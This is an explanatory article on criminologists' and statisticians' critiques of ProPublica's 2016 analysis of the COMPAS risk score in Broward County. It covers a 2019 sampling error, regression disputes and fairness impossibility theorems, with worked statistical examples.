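# Criminologists' and statisticians' critiques of ProPublica's "Machine Bias" analysis

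## ProPublica's analysis and a sampling error found in 2019

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that American courts, jails and probation offices use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article that compared the scores of several thousand Florida defendants with later arrest records. ProPublica concluded in the subtitle that the software was "biased against blacks."

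Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the finding. Criminologists objected that ProPublica had not tested for bias the way their field does, and statisticians showed that the racial gap at the center of the story follows from unequal rearrest rates. The records that ProPublica published became a standard test set for research on algorithmic fairness, a practice that *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticizes at length. An error in those records, which nobody reported until 2019, therefore affected later research as well as ProPublica's story.

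### The score and its use in Broward County

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. The company now trades as Equivant. According to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a University of New Mexico report, hundreds of US jurisdictions use the company's COMPAS tool.

The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as past offenses, jailed parents, friends who take drugs, and fights at school, but not race. Northpointe converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high. It keeps the exact calculation secret, so outsiders have to judge the scores by their results.

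Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, adopted COMPAS in 2008 because its jails were crowded and the sheriff's office did not want to build another jail. According to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), staff interviewed newly jailed people for about twenty minutes, usually before the first appearance hearing, where a judge decides on release. Each person got separate scores for general reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. The county also based supervision on a combined score. People who scored 5 or below reported in person every other month, and staff recommended electronic monitoring for those who scored 8 or above.

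Blomberg and colleagues found it hard to determine how much the scores influenced the judge. John Hurley, who handled most of these hearings, told ProPublica in 2016 that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years." The county did not use the scores in sentencing. ProPublica found a slight correlation between scores and time in jail before trial, but said poverty might explain it as easily as the judge's use of the score. A "false positive" in the later error counts for Broward is a person who had a higher score on file at a bail hearing, and nobody has shown that each such person spent longer in jail because of it.

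### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward had scored in 2013 and 2014. They set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

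ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, a window it took from Northpointe's guide. It did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. The data therefore record rearrest, which can differ from actual offending wherever the police watch some people more closely than others.

For its central test, ProPublica grouped medium and high scores (5 or more) as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. It then compared the rating with the outcome for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 were white.

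| Group and rating | No new arrest | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low risk | 990 | 532 |
| Black, higher risk | 805 | 1,369 |
| White, low risk | 1,139 | 461 |
| White, higher risk | 349 | 505 |

Almost every number in the later dispute comes out of these eight cells.

The base rate is the share of a group with a new arrest within two years. It was 51 percent for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

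The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk rating. It was 45 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people who had a low rating. It was 28 percent for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 percent for white defendants (461 of 966). ProPublica's story centered on this pattern, in which mistakes tended to overstate black defendants' risk and understate white defendants' risk.

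The positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who had a new arrest. It was similar for the two groups, at 63 percent for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854).

Both results are correct, and they count the same people. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants and 349 white defendants as higher risk. Those are 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white defendants who had no new arrest, but 37 percent of the black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants who were rated higher risk. Which group fares worse therefore depends on the denominator. The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in July 2016, when it wrote that 45 percent of black "higher risk defendants were misclassified," against 23 percent of white ones. The correct figures for that description are 37 percent for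 black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants.

Calibration is a stricter criterion related to predictive value. It requires a given score to correspond to the same rearrest rate in every group. The table has only two risk bands, so it allows only a rough check. Among defendants rated low risk, 35 percent of black and 29 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Among those rated higher risk, the rates were 63 percent for black and 59 percent for white defendants. The rates were roughly similar across groups, but higher for black defendants in both bands.

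The choice of 5 as the dividing line did not create the gap in false positives. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

ProPublica ran two further tests. A logistic regression on 6,172 defendants estimated the odds of a higher-risk rating, controlling for age, sex, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant was later arrested again. By this estimate, Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score than white defendants with the same characteristics. For the separate violence score, the figure was 77 percent.

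ProPublica tested how well the score predicts new arrests with a Cox survival model, which follows each person until a new arrest or the end of the records. The score ranked black and white defendants about equally well. High scorers had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of low scorers among white defendants and 2.99 times among black defendants. ProPublica concluded from this difference that the score worked differently by race. The criminologists dispute ProPublica's interpretation of both models.

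ProPublica based its conclusion on the error rates and used the regression as support. It reported that COMPAS made mistakes at about the same overall rate for both races "but in very different ways," and that criminal history did not explain the difference.

In July 2016 Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias ("unequivocally," according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*), arguing that its ratings were equally predictive for black and white defendants. It called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

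ProPublica granted that a group with more rearrests will have more people rated higher risk, but called this "true, but not the whole story." COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants higher risk, though only 51 percent were rearrested, and 35 percent of white defendants, of whom 39 percent were rearrested. ProPublica argued that the software therefore overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. This argument depends on the rearrest rates, which were wrong.

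### The 998 extra defendants

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) revealed the mistake. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working in a personal capacity, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica's arrest records stopped on April 1, 2016, so a file of people with two full years of follow-up should have contained nobody screened after April 1, 2014. The file contained 998 people screened after that date, some as late as the end of 2014, and all of them had a new arrest.

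ProPublica could observe a defendant screened in October 2014 for eighteen months at most. If no new arrest turned up in that time, ProPublica dropped the person, since an arrest might still have come in the remaining six months of the two-year period. If an arrest did turn up, the two-year outcome was already known, and ProPublica kept the person. Each decision seems sensible by itself, but together they meant that the only people screened that late who stayed in the file were those with a new arrest. In Barenstein's quarterly figures, between 35 and 38 percent of people in the file screened up to March 2014 had a new arrest within two years. In the quarters after that, the share jumps to 99 or 100 percent.

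Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had meant to build the file this way. ProPublica said it removed people with less than two years of information, and its *Technical Response to Northpointe* described the regression sample as an "apples to apples comparison" for that reason. Blomberg and colleagues had already explained the need for equal follow-up in their 2010 study of the same score in the same county.

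Dropping everyone screened after April 1, 2014, whether or not they were rearrested, corrects the error and leaves 6,216 people. The number rearrested within two years falls from 3,251 to 2,253, so ProPublica had included 44 percent more rearrested people than it should have. The base rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. A January 2014 cutoff gives 36.3 percent. As a further check, Barenstein estimated the rate from the fuller file of 10,331 defendants with a survival analysis, which requires no two-year cutoff, and got 34 percent.

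| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Removing the 998 extra people does not change the false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and all 998 had one. The rates remain 805 of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 for white defendants.

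The sampling error could have changed the false negative rate, which is calculated only from rearrested defendants, the group ProPublica had too many of. The rate held steady because the extra people had much the same scores as the other rearrested defendants. About 62 percent of them had a higher-risk rating, compared with 63 percent of the rest. For the same reason, the correction barely changes the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rearrested person had a higher score than a randomly chosen person with no new arrest.

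The correction necessarily changes the predictive values. It removes 623 people whom COMPAS rated higher risk and who did have a new arrest, but keeps all 1,282 whom it wrongly rated higher risk. The share of higher-risk ratings that were correct therefore drops from 61 to 52 percent.

ProPublica's best-known finding holds despite its data error. Its remark that the score was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" is weaker, because the 61 percent behind it falls to 52 percent in the corrected file. But a coin flip was a poor comparison. The 61 percent was a predictive value, which is more naturally compared with the base rate. The base rate was 45 percent in the published file and is 36 percent in the corrected one, so the predictive value is 16 points higher in both, and the rating is about as informative as before.

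The correction most weakens one half of the July 2016 argument about over- and underestimation, the claim that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk. In Barenstein's corrected counts, COMPAS rated 32 percent of white defendants higher risk and 30 percent had a new arrest, so the underestimate disappears. The overestimate for black defendants grows, with 57 percent rated higher risk and 43 percent rearrested. Neither comparison should carry much weight, because both treat a score of 5 as a forecast that the person will be rearrested, which overstates what a medium rating means.

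Correcting the error also weakens Northpointe's claim that the scores are "equally predictive" for both races. The gap in predictive value widens from about 4 percentage points to 6, and among defendants rated higher risk, white defendants are now clearly less likely than black defendants to have a new arrest. The statisticians' argument depends only on the gap in base rates, which barely changes, at 12 or 13 points either way.

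The correction also does not cover everything ProPublica published. Barenstein did not rerun the regression, which used a subset of the same faulty file. In that subset, 46 percent of people had a new arrest. The two-year file for violent crime has the same flaw.

None of ProPublica's critics in 2016 noticed the sampling error. Northpointe's researchers and the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp worked from ProPublica's files, and Barenstein points out that both groups published rearrest rates that were too high. He also redrew charts from several later papers on algorithmic fairness and found that the levels fell but the relative patterns by race and sex held. Bao and colleagues repeated his finding in 2021 and raised another problem that his correction does not fix. A pretrial score is supposed to cover the period until the case closes, and a later arrest calls for a new assessment.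 ProPublica's two-year window ran past that point for some defendants, so it counted some rearrests that the score was not meant to cover.

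## The criminologists' rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Criminologists' main reply to ProPublica was *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp 2016), published in September 2016 in *Federal Probation*, a journal of the US courts. The paper reanalyzed ProPublica's data and found no evidence that COMPAS was racially biased. Anthony Flores was at California State University, Bakersfield, and Kristin Bechtel was at the Crime and Justice Institute. Christopher Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office and had helped test the risk tool that federal probation officers use.

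When Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote their rejoinder, both political parties were willing to consider cutting prison numbers, and the three thought risk scores could help do it "in a scientific way." They said they wrote it because they feared that one bad study in a large news outlet would scare policymakers off the scores. A representative of the federal defenders, quoted in a later ProPublica story about a sentencing bill, had already wondered whether new tools would show similar racial biases. The three also argued that decades of research had found scores more accurate than professional judgment alone, and that scores could make the system less biased than it is now even if police, prosecutors and judges are biased.

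Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp did not endorse COMPAS or support using risk scores at sentencing, though they favored using them at some other stages. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), Holsinger, Lowenkamp, Flores and colleagues stated that none of them had ties to Northpointe. equivant nonetheless cites the 2016 article on its website as a refutation of ProPublica. Colleagues commented on the article before publication, but its authors acknowledge that it had no blind review.

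### Bias as the testing profession defines it

Flores and colleagues took their definition of bias from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. Under that definition, a test has predictive bias if it is not calibrated, meaning that the same score corresponds to different outcomes in different groups.

If 60 percent of white defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 had a new arrest, but only 50 percent of black defendants with that score did, a 7 would overstate black defendants' risk compared with white defendants'. If the two rates matched at every score, the scores would have no predictive bias, even if far more black defendants scored 7 or above. Statisticians test for predictive bias by fitting a line from score to outcome in each group. A different intercept means that one group has more new arrests at every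 score, and a different slope means that an extra point adds more risk in one group than in the other.

By this definition, a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of treating it as such, and wrote that the reporters did not "appear to be aware" that testing standards existed. The second charge is slightly overstated, because ProPublica had described a study in which Jennifer Skeem and Lowenkamp applied those standards to data on 34,000 federal offenders and attributed the racial difference in scores to something other than bias. But ProPublica took its method from a smaller study in corrections. In 2006, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional program compared error rates among 532 men on work release. He found that another risk tool had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans and 27.7 percent of white men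 as high risk.

ProPublica never said which definition of bias it was using. Abe Gong (2016), who had posted his own analysis of the data online, asked Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, whether ProPublica was claiming that the score was statistically biased or that it was unfair even without statistical bias. Larson told him to "take a closer look at our published articles," and Gong answered that he had read them all more than once.

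### What the re-analysis found

Flores and colleagues kept only the black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year files. That left 5,278 people for the analysis of any new arrest (3,175 black and 2,103 white) and 3,967 for the analysis of violent arrests. The table below shows the share of each group with a new arrest and, in its last row, the AUC. The arrest rates are too high because of the sampling mistake that Barenstein later found.

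| | White, any arrest | Black, any arrest | White, violent arrest | Black, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium score | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High score | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| All scores | 39% | 52% | 12% | 21% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and by the benchmarks Flores and colleagues cite, 0.64 is a medium effect and 0.71 a large one. The AUCs for black and white defendants did not differ significantly. ProPublica had itself reported that the score ranked both groups about equally well, so this finding does not contradict its conclusions, although Flores and colleagues said it did.

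Equal AUCs also cannot show that a score treats two groups alike, because each group's AUC is based only on comparisons among its own members. If Northpointe added two points to every black defendant's score (ignoring the ceiling at 10), the order among black defendants would stay the same and so would their AUC, but many more of them would count as higher risk.

The same problem affects a dispute over ROC curves, which plot the share of rearrested people a score flags against the share of others it flags, at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the area under this curve. Northpointe had argued that the curves for the two races were very similar, and ProPublica replied that Northpointe had smoothed them and so hidden differences. But ProPublica's finding could hold even if the curves were identical, because the same cutoff can fall at a different point on the curve for each race. In Flores and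 colleagues' counts, a cutoff of 5 flags 50 percent of the rearrested white defendants and 22 percent of the other white defendants. For black defendants the figures are 72 and 42 percent, a different point that can lie on nearly the same curve.

The regression models are better evidence, because they can detect a shift in one group's scores. Among people of the same age and sex, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest that white defendants had. Adding the COMPAS score reduced that odds ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. The interaction term, which tests whether the slope differs between the groups, was 0.99, where 1 means no difference, and it was not significant either.

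The estimated odds ratio for race is slightly above 1, which counts heavily against the idea that COMPAS inflated black defendants' scores relative to their later arrests. Inflated scores would push the ratio below 1, because black defendants would then have fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score.

The models do not quite apply the standard, though, because they hold age and sex constant, while the standard compares everyone who has the same score. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average, so controlling for age may hide part of a racial gap. In Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's own counts, the gap among low scorers is 6 percentage points, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Some of that gap may arise because the low band covers several scores, and black defendants in it could have more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s and 2s.

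The results for violent crime fit Flores and colleagues' conclusion less well. Race is still significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 once the score is in the model, although they report that it is not. In their table, adding race improves the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, from -1644.70 to -1642.12. Doubling that difference gives a test statistic of 5.16 and a p-value of about 0.02, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. (The same calculation for any new arrest gives about 0.19.) The violence result does not pass the threshold of 0.001 that they recommended for ProPublica's sample of over 10,000, but their own violence file is less than half that size.

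The odds ratio for race in that model is 1.24, so black defendants had more violent arrests than white defendants with the same score, age and sex. If this is predictive bias, it is the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged, because the score understates black defendants' risk of a violent arrest relative to white defendants'. Heavier policing could produce the same pattern without any difference in behavior, and the authors list their reliance on arrests as a limitation.

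### Pretrial defendants and the cutoff

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe built its general and violent recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, such as probationers. ProPublica kept only pretrial defendants, and it did not count arrests for missing court, which pretrial tools are usually meant to predict. Flores and colleagues called this alone "sufficient grounds to discredit" ProPublica's study.

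ProPublica had already answered similar complaints from Northpointe in July 2016 by explaining that Broward mainly used the scores before trial. That is a good answer, because if the scales are unsuitable for pretrial defendants, the fault lies first with the county that used them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) suggest as much in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, where they list Broward as having used the wrong COMPAS score. Flores and colleagues said they were not addressing the county's practice. Their objection would also invalidate their own re-analysis, which uses the same pretrial defendants to conclude that COMPAS predicts well for both races.

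Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also objected to the way ProPublica split the scores in two. They argued that COMPAS gives probabilities, and that treating a medium or high score as a forecast of rearrest is like expecting an insurance agent to name which drivers will crash. Larson's reply to Gong applies here too. He said that whoever uses the score will pick a threshold, and people above it will face more consequences. Insurers similarly charge some drivers more without knowing which ones will crash.

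Flores and colleagues complained more specifically about the cutoff. They said researchers should analyze a tool with three risk bands twice, once with medium grouped with high and once with medium grouped with low. They did so and reported that "a somewhat different pattern" emerged.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, medium and high flagged | 22% | 42% |
| False positive rate, only high flagged | 5% | 14% |
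| False negative rate, medium and high flagged | 50% | 28% |
| False negative rate, only high flagged | 80% | 62% |

At the higher cutoff, far fewer defendants without a new arrest are wrongly flagged, and the gap between the black and white false positive rates narrows from 20 percentage points to 9. But the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rises from 1.9 to 2.9. ProPublica had also run this check, with nearly the same result, so the objection does not overturn its finding.

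### The Cox model

The criminologists make a stronger case against ProPublica's conclusion, drawn from its survival model, that the score worked differently by race. In that model, high scorers were arrested at 3.61 times the rate of low scorers among white defendants and 2.99 times the rate among black defendants. The p-value for the difference between these ratios was 0.0574, and for the equivalent difference among medium scorers it was 0.0578. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and Flores and colleagues pointed out that even trivial differences can be significant in such a large sample. They accused ProPublica of "data torturing." ProPublica had at least printed the p-values, and it reported that the violence score showed no such difference by race.

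The critics said that ProPublica should have looked at the size of the effect and its margin of error, both of which can be calculated from ProPublica's published figures. The ratio for black defendants is 0.83 times the ratio for white defendants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.01. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a fairly large one.

Even if the difference were real, it would not mean that high scores overstated black defendants' risk. By ProPublica's coefficients, black defendants were rearrested at 1.32 times the rate of white defendants in the low band and 1.09 times in the high band. The ratio of the high-band rate to the low-band rate is smaller for black defendants because low-scoring black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate than low-scoring white defendants.

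In its July 2016 response, ProPublica wrongly inferred from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. The ratios, 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, measure how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds of a new arrest. The rating raises the odds more for white defendants, but they start from a lower base rate. ProPublica's own table shows that 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63 percent of black defendants. ProPublica also said that black defendants with higher scores were less risky than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. Flores and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, but their models do not control for criminal history.

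### The regression behind "45 percent"

ProPublica's regression on higher-risk ratings controlled for whether the person later had a new arrest. Flores and colleagues called this a "statistical oddity" because the score comes before the arrest, so ProPublica seemed to have reversed cause and effect. ProPublica answered that it was not trying to predict rearrest, but to find out whether black defendants got higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants.

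That is a legitimate question, and a regression can describe a pattern even when it uses a later event to predict an earlier one. A false positive rate is also calculated by taking people with a known outcome and checking their earlier scores. But holding the outcome constant does not hold risk constant, because two people may both go two years without an arrest even though one was much more likely to be arrested. If COMPAS scores reflect that difference through facts missing from the regression, and those facts are more common in one racial group, the race coefficient will reflect it too.

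ProPublica's figure from the regression is also easy to misread. The coefficient for black defendants is 0.477, which means their odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.61 times those of similar white defendants. ProPublica converted the odds to probabilities, but only for the regression's reference group of men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new arrest. In that group, a black man's estimated chance of a higher-risk rating is 25.9 percent, which is 45 percent higher than a white man's 17.9 percent.

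The same model gives very different figures for other people. A man under 25 with five prior offenses, a felony charge and a later arrest has about an 86 percent chance of a higher-risk rating if he is white and a 91 percent chance if he is black, a relative difference of only 6 percent. The statement "Black defendants were 45 percent more likely" is therefore not true of black defendants in general. The 77 percent figure for the violence score comes from the same conversion.

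### The age problem

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) raised a more serious objection four years later in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone within a group as if they were the same age. But COMPAS scores fall with age, and the median age in Broward was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If black defendants within an age group tend to be younger, they will have higher scores for that reason, and the regression will attribute the difference to race.

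Rudin and colleagues did not have the formula, so they estimated the effect of age from the lowest scores in the data at each age. Someone with no record before the current arrest should have about the lowest score possible at their age, so these scores should show what age alone contributes. They lie on a curve, although Northpointe's guide describes the score as a weighted sum that includes age, which would put them on a straight line. On the raw scale that Northpointe converts to scores from 1 to 10, the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about the curve.

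They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race made little difference. In their linear model, it reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They hypothesized that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are known.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a consistent gap between two groups adds little to the typical error. If half the defendants scored 0.2 points above otherwise similar people, leaving race out would raise the typical error from 0.562 to about 0.571, close to the change that Rudin and colleagues found. Yet on the age curve, 0.2 points separates young defendants three or four years apart. Rudin and colleagues also lacked most of the questionnaire answers, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score. They say that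 nobody outside Northpointe can verify their account.

Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. In their abstract, they call the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, which overstates the result, since the gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large. But the rule shows that age differences alone can produce the pattern of errors ProPublica found. ProPublica's regression controlled for age and prior offenses, which suggests that the reporters would have accepted racial differences arising from those two factors, but the error rates they reported control for neither.

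The regression still shows that Black defendants in Broward more often got a higher-risk rating than white defendants in the same broad age group with the same sex, number of prior offenses, level of charge and later arrest record. It cannot show whether that difference comes from finer differences in age, answers to the questionnaire, or something that stands in for race. ProPublica also ran the regression on a data set with too many rearrested people.

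## The statisticians' argument that unequal base rates produce the gap

By October 2016, ProPublica had correctly found that, among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. The criminologists had correctly found that a given score went with similar rearrest rates in both groups. On October 17, the *Washington Post* ran *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, in which Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and Sharad Goel of Stanford and Avi Feller of Berkeley asked whether any score could have avoided the first result while keeping the second.

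The four researchers reanalyzed ProPublica's data on about 5,000 defendants. Of those with the highest score, 81 percent were arrested again, compared with 22 percent of those with the lowest. At a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants were arrested again, and the rates for the two groups roughly matched at the other nine scores too.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
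| Base rate | 39% | 52% |
| Rated higher risk | 33% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 42% |

They argued that the gaps in the last two rows are "mathematically guaranteed" if black defendants have the higher base rate and people in the same risk band are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. Under those conditions, a group can have a higher overall rearrest rate only if a larger share of its members is in the higher band. Some people in that band are not rearrested, so the group has proportionally more false positives. It also has proportionally fewer people who are not rearrested, so its false positives make up a larger share of them. Sampling error in ProPublica's data does not affect this argument.

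### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 300 people each, and a tool rates 200 people in group A and 100 in group B as higher risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the people rated higher risk and 30 percent of those rated low have a new arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 120 | 60 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 80 | 40 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 30 | 60 |
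| Low risk, no new arrest | 70 | 140 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 53% (80 of 150) | 22% (40 of 180) |
| False negative rate | 20% (30 of 150) | 50% (60 of 120) |

A rating means exactly the same in both groups, yet group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's. The base rates differ by only ten points, a smaller gap than in Broward.

The premise that black and white defendants in the same risk band have equal rearrest rates holds only roughly in Broward, where black defendants had somewhat higher rates in both bands. This difference made the gap in false positives smaller. If both groups had been rearrested at the overall rate for each band (62 percent in the higher band and 32 percent in the lower), COMPAS would have had to rate 65 percent of black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants higher risk to match their base rates. The false positive rates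 would then have been 51 percent for black defendants and 16 percent for white defendants, instead of 45 and 23. A version of COMPAS that met Northpointe's standard perfectly would therefore have shown a larger disparity by ProPublica's measure.

### The identity and the impossibility theorem

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

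FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. A share p of the group has a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of those people. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags, as a share of the group, by the share of people with no new arrest, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. The result is 1 × 2/3 × 0.8, or 53 percent, for group A and 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.5, or 22 percent, for group B.

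If a score has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. One of them can be equalized, but this can require many more errors of the other kind. Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the false positive rate for black defendants in Broward to the rate for white defendants while keeping the predictive values equal. COMPAS would have had to give a low rating to about 70 percent of the black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28 percent.

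The other option is to let the predictive values differ. If black defendants had had the same two error rates as white defendants, 70 percent of the black defendants rated higher risk would have been rearrested, compared with 59 percent of the white ones. A judge would then have good reason to take the rating less seriously for a white defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found this unacceptable, and wrote in the *Post* that a score of 7 should mean the same for everyone. Chouldechova thought unequal predictive values might be the best choice in some cases. Both accept the equation, but it does not determine which kind of equality to give up.

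Chouldechova also showed why the gap matters even if it is unavoidable. If a court added 30 days in jail for every higher-risk rating, the average difference in jail time between black and white defendants with no new arrest would be 30 days times the difference in their false positive rates. In Broward, that would mean about six extra days on average for black defendants. The gap also persisted among people with few or no prior offenses. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants' odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and level of charge. She entered age in years, so the broad age groups that Rudin and colleagues criticized in ProPublica's regression cannot explain her result, although a linear age term would still miss the nonlinear relationship they found.

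Chouldechova's equation applies to a score with a cutoff, and Flores and colleagues had complained about ProPublica's cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cutoff. They treated each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, a share z of the people with score z have a new arrest.
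- Balance for the negative class: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have a new arrest. Let x be the average score of people with no new arrest and y the average score of those with one. In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, 0.5x + 0.5y must equal 0.5. In a group with a base rate of 40 percent, 0.6x + 0.4y must equal 0.4. Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy both equations, which means prediction must be perfect.

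When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but the general way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They recommended none of the conditions over the others, and their theorem applies equally to human judges who estimate risk. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist, showing that no such checklist can certify that a model is fair.

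### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk of a violent arrest is above 25 percent and releases everyone else. They wrote that legal and economic ideas of fairness mostly concern the margin, which here is the 25 percent line. The judge treats people equally if the line is in the same place for everyone. But a false positive rate depends on how many people are on each side of the line, including those far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

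A higher false positive rate for black defendants does not by itself show whether they face a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or whether more of them are above a threshold that applies to everyone. The same would be true even if base rates were equal, because two groups with the same average risk can still differ in how many of their members are at high risk.

In the 2023 journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrated this with diabetes screening. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have the disease. One proposal is to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent. Under that rule, 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes would get a blood test, compared with 67 percent of white Americans without it. Equalizing the two figures would mean testing some white Americans who do not need a test or skipping some Asian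 Americans who do.

The diabetes example shows that unequal false positive rates can arise without unfairness, but it does not show that they are harmless in bail decisions. Patients who take an unnecessary blood test lose little, and the test is meant to help them, whereas defendants who are jailed unnecessarily lose a great deal for the benefit of other people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argued against using the false positive rate as a target, partly because it can fall when predictions get worse. Their own model for Broward ranked black and white defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. They then made its predictions for black defendants less precise by assigning low-risk and high-risk people the same average risk. That average was below the detention threshold, so fewer black defendants were above it. The black false positive rate matched the white one only when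 the AUC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

A group's false positive rate can also fall when its treatment gets worse. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more black people with minor drug offenses, and judges release them because they are unlikely to commit violence. The number of wrongly detained black defendants stays the same, but the number who do not reoffend goes up, so the rate goes down.

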